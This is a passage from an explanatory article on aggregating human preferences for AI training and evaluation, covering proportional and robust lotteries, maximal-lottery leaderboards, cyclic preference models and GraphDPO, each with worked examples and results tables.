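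The result is less precise when there is a popular compromise. If everyone ranks D second, D's lowest support is 11, and the four limits add up to 30. D gets 11/30, or 37%, although nobody ranks it first. Each of the other options gets 63% of its proportional share. No method that uses only pairwise votes can avoid this problem completely, because different sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise votes.

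Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner. D beats every rival, so always choosing the Condorcet winner would mean giving D a probability of 1 and leaving nothing for A, B and C. Kim and colleagues add an adjustable parameter that shifts probability towards options with higher limits. At one extreme the method is proportional, and at the other it becomes minimax, which always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one.

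In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional version's choices won 60% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. But it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while each of the other methods gave no probability to at least one group's favourite. The proportional version also reduced the benefit of misreporting preferences.

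The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model to choose among ten colours, using 1,000 simulated people. Under their method, the worst-served group's colour received only 9% of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimisation (DPO). On a dataset of ordinary instructions, with groups that preferred different writing styles, the worst-served group received 50% of its share under their method and 38% under DPO. The last two figures are less certain because they rely on another AI model to classify the responses.

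### Comparing AI models by lottery

Lotteries can also replace a single ranking on a leaderboard. LMArena, a website where people compare AI models' answers, ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the models with positive probability in a maximal lottery as a top group, without ranking them against each other.

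The members of this group can change abruptly. In an invented example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. Within each language, every comparison is 80% to 20%. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the lottery always picks model 1. If they cast 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 with a probability of 49.5% each.

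Khalaf and colleagues therefore define a *robust lottery*, which maximises the lowest win rate across all groups and rivals. In the example, it picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 the rest. Its win rate never falls below 40%, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers.

On LMArena votes divided into four groups by language, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The larger set of models came from differences between languages and does not show that the pooled votes contained a cycle.

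Another approach is to calculate a separate lottery for each task. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) train a model called NashEval to predict this lottery from a description of the task. People usually compare only a few AI agents on each task, and the choice of agents may depend on the task. NashEval therefore estimates the missing results, and corrects errors in these estimates by also estimating how likely each comparison was to be made.

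Ma and colleagues measured the average margin by which the best rival could beat each method's choice, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is a unanimous defeat. They tested ten language models on 8,742 prompts and five driving agents in 256 situations:

| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval, a lottery for each task | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Best Bradley-Terry method, scores for each task | 0.395 | 0.099 |
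| One maximal lottery for all tasks | 0.423 | 0.105 |

For the language models, most of the improvement came from accounting for the prompt. Allowing cycles helped more with the driving agents. Even NashEval's result for language models is far from ideal, since a margin of 0.380 means losing to the best rival by 69% to 31%.

Ma and colleagues write that NashEval beat every competitor head to head, but in their own results a simpler Bradley-Terry method narrowly beat it on the language models, by 0.014. The votes in both tests came from three judges with consistent preferences, so the experiments show how the method handles disagreement among judges but provide little evidence about how often people's votes form cycles.

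### Models that can express a cycle

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. Comparing every pair of responses directly is slow, so a *general preference model* converts each response into a list of numbers and calculates the comparisons from these lists.

In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and it beats every response less than half a turn ahead of it. Three equally spaced points form a cycle, but no point can beat all three because they don't fit within half a turn. This version therefore cannot represent the 19-voter example with D added, where D beats A, B and C.

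A second circle solves this problem by representing D's wins separately. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that any fixed number of circles will still fail for some cycles. But its proof considers only one way of placing the responses, and its own two-circle construction puts a dominant response above a regular cycle of any length.

The paper's alternative is the *hybrid reward-cyclic model*, which adds an ordinary reward difference to the general preference model. D can then simply have a high reward. This is the same kind of split into scores and circulation that we applied to margins, but on the Bradley-Terry scale, where 0 means an even split. For the original 19 voters, the rounded values are:

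| Link | Actual support | Value on the Bradley-Terry scale | Reward difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 68% | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| C over A | 74% | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| A over B | 58% | 0.32 | −0.39 | 0.71 |

Together, the two parts reproduce all three majorities exactly. The rewards represent everything the group agrees on only if the cyclic part favours no response on average. The researchers checked a trained model and found that its cyclic part favoured some responses on average, so that part probably contained some information about overall quality.

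The first test of the hybrid model used the artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, with an added fourth response that was better than the three on the cycle. The models first learned that the fourth response was best, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then began to learn the cycle. The hybrid model learned faster and ended with higher accuracy than a general preference model with two circles. A general preference model with one circle failed to learn the cycle.

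A model that uses only rewards can get at most five of the six comparisons right, or 83%. The test therefore shows that the hybrid model can learn a pattern that a reward model cannot represent. Because the researchers built the cycles themselves, the test does not measure how common the pattern is in human feedback.

Results on an ordinary benchmark were much closer. RewardBench 2 mainly tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses:

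| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best general preference model | Best hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them. In one version of the Llama model, removing supposedly useful parts of the design raised the score. The benchmark also doesn't require a model to represent cycles, so the additional numbers may have raised the score just by helping the model judge quality.

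The researchers then used the preference models to train a language model by self-play. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judges responses to difficult prompts, the best hybrid version won 46.8% of comparisons with a fixed opponent. The version based on Bradley-Terry won 40.9%, and the one based on the general preference model won 42.1%.

But this hybrid version initially gave more weight to rewards. By the paper's formula, the cyclic part had no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while the rewards had more than their normal weight throughout. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence that learning cyclic preferences makes responses better.

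### Training on a partial order

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphDPO, an extension of DPO. The method sorts several responses to the same prompt into classes from best to worst and trains the model to prefer each response to those in worse classes. It never compares responses in the same class.

Each response gets a score s that measures how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. For response i, the loss is

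−sᵢ + ln(e^(sᵢ) + sum of e^(sₖ) over all strictly worse responses k)

Training reduces the average of these losses. Suppose responses a and b are correct and c and d are wrong. The method compares both a and b with c and d, but doesn't train the model to rank a above b. If there are only two responses and one is better, the formula is the same as in DPO.

Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, sampling eight responses per prompt. The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS):

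| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with one good and one bad response | 87.05% | 82.70% | 68.35% |
| PRO, which ranks all eight responses | 88.82% | 82.30% | 68.84% |
| GraphDPO | 92.42% | 87.40% | 72.93% |

Adding verified solutions to the training data raised GraphDPO's scores by a further 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Answers to the mathematics problems fell into only two classes, correct and incorrect, so these results mainly show the benefit of not inventing an order among equally good answers. In the programming evaluation, the classes depended on the share of tests a program passed, but only 18% of prompts produced three or more classes.

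GraphDPO does not accept cyclic votes. It assumes that the preferences are transitive and that the resulting graph has no cycles. If we ignored this and entered A over B, B over C and C over A, the loss would be lowest when all three scores were equal. A developer would have to remove or merge the cycle first, and the choice of method would determine what the model learns:

| Method applied to the 19 votes | Classes | What GraphDPO would learn |
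|---|---|---|
| Merging the cycle | A, B and C together | nothing |
| Strong partial order | B and C above A | prefer B and C to A |
| Schulze, ranked pairs or Kemeny | B above C above A | the full ranking |

The classes are also less flexible than a partial order. The three voters' unanimity order ranks only one pair, z above w. If we put x in the same class as z, the method also ranks x above w, and if we put x in the same class as w, it also ranks z above x. The general formula could include only the comparison between z and w, but Liu and colleagues did not test it on orders that do not form classes or on noisy human preferences.

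### Responding when a pair is unranked

If a pair is left out of training, the model can keep its earlier preference between the two options, even though that preference did not come from the voters. Suppose we train on the strong partial order for the 19 voters, in which B and C are both above A but not ranked against each other. Ideally, training raises the scores of B and C equally. If the original model wrote B three times as often as C, the trained model will then do the same.

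A system could instead show the user both B and C. This suits questions of opinion, and it still uses the group's judgement by leaving out A. But a cautious order such as the unanimity order may leave too many responses to show, and an AI agent that has to book one flight cannot act on two answers.

The system could also let the user decide, or choose a response that fits preferences the user has already stated. Either approach is reasonable when the user bears most of the consequences, but neither settles a question about a shared budget, because the decision affects all the people who disagree. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

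A natural default for an AI agent is to leave things as they are unless the partial order ranks the new option higher. Such an agent avoids harmful sequences of swaps but may miss improvements, like a committee whose members hold vetoes. The default therefore needs its own justification, particularly if one side of a dispute benefits from the status quo.

Another possibility is to look for a new response. Voters in an election must choose from the candidates on the ballot, but a language model can write a compromise like D, which beat all three options in the cycle. The Habermas Machine attempts something similar with groups of people. It drafts several group statements from the participants' written opinions, predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and combines the predicted rankings with Schulze's method.

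Schulze's method can leave several drafts unbeaten, as it does with x, y and z, so the system needs another rule to pick one. The participants then criticise that draft and the system writes new ones, which gives the group a chance to find a statement that more of them accept.
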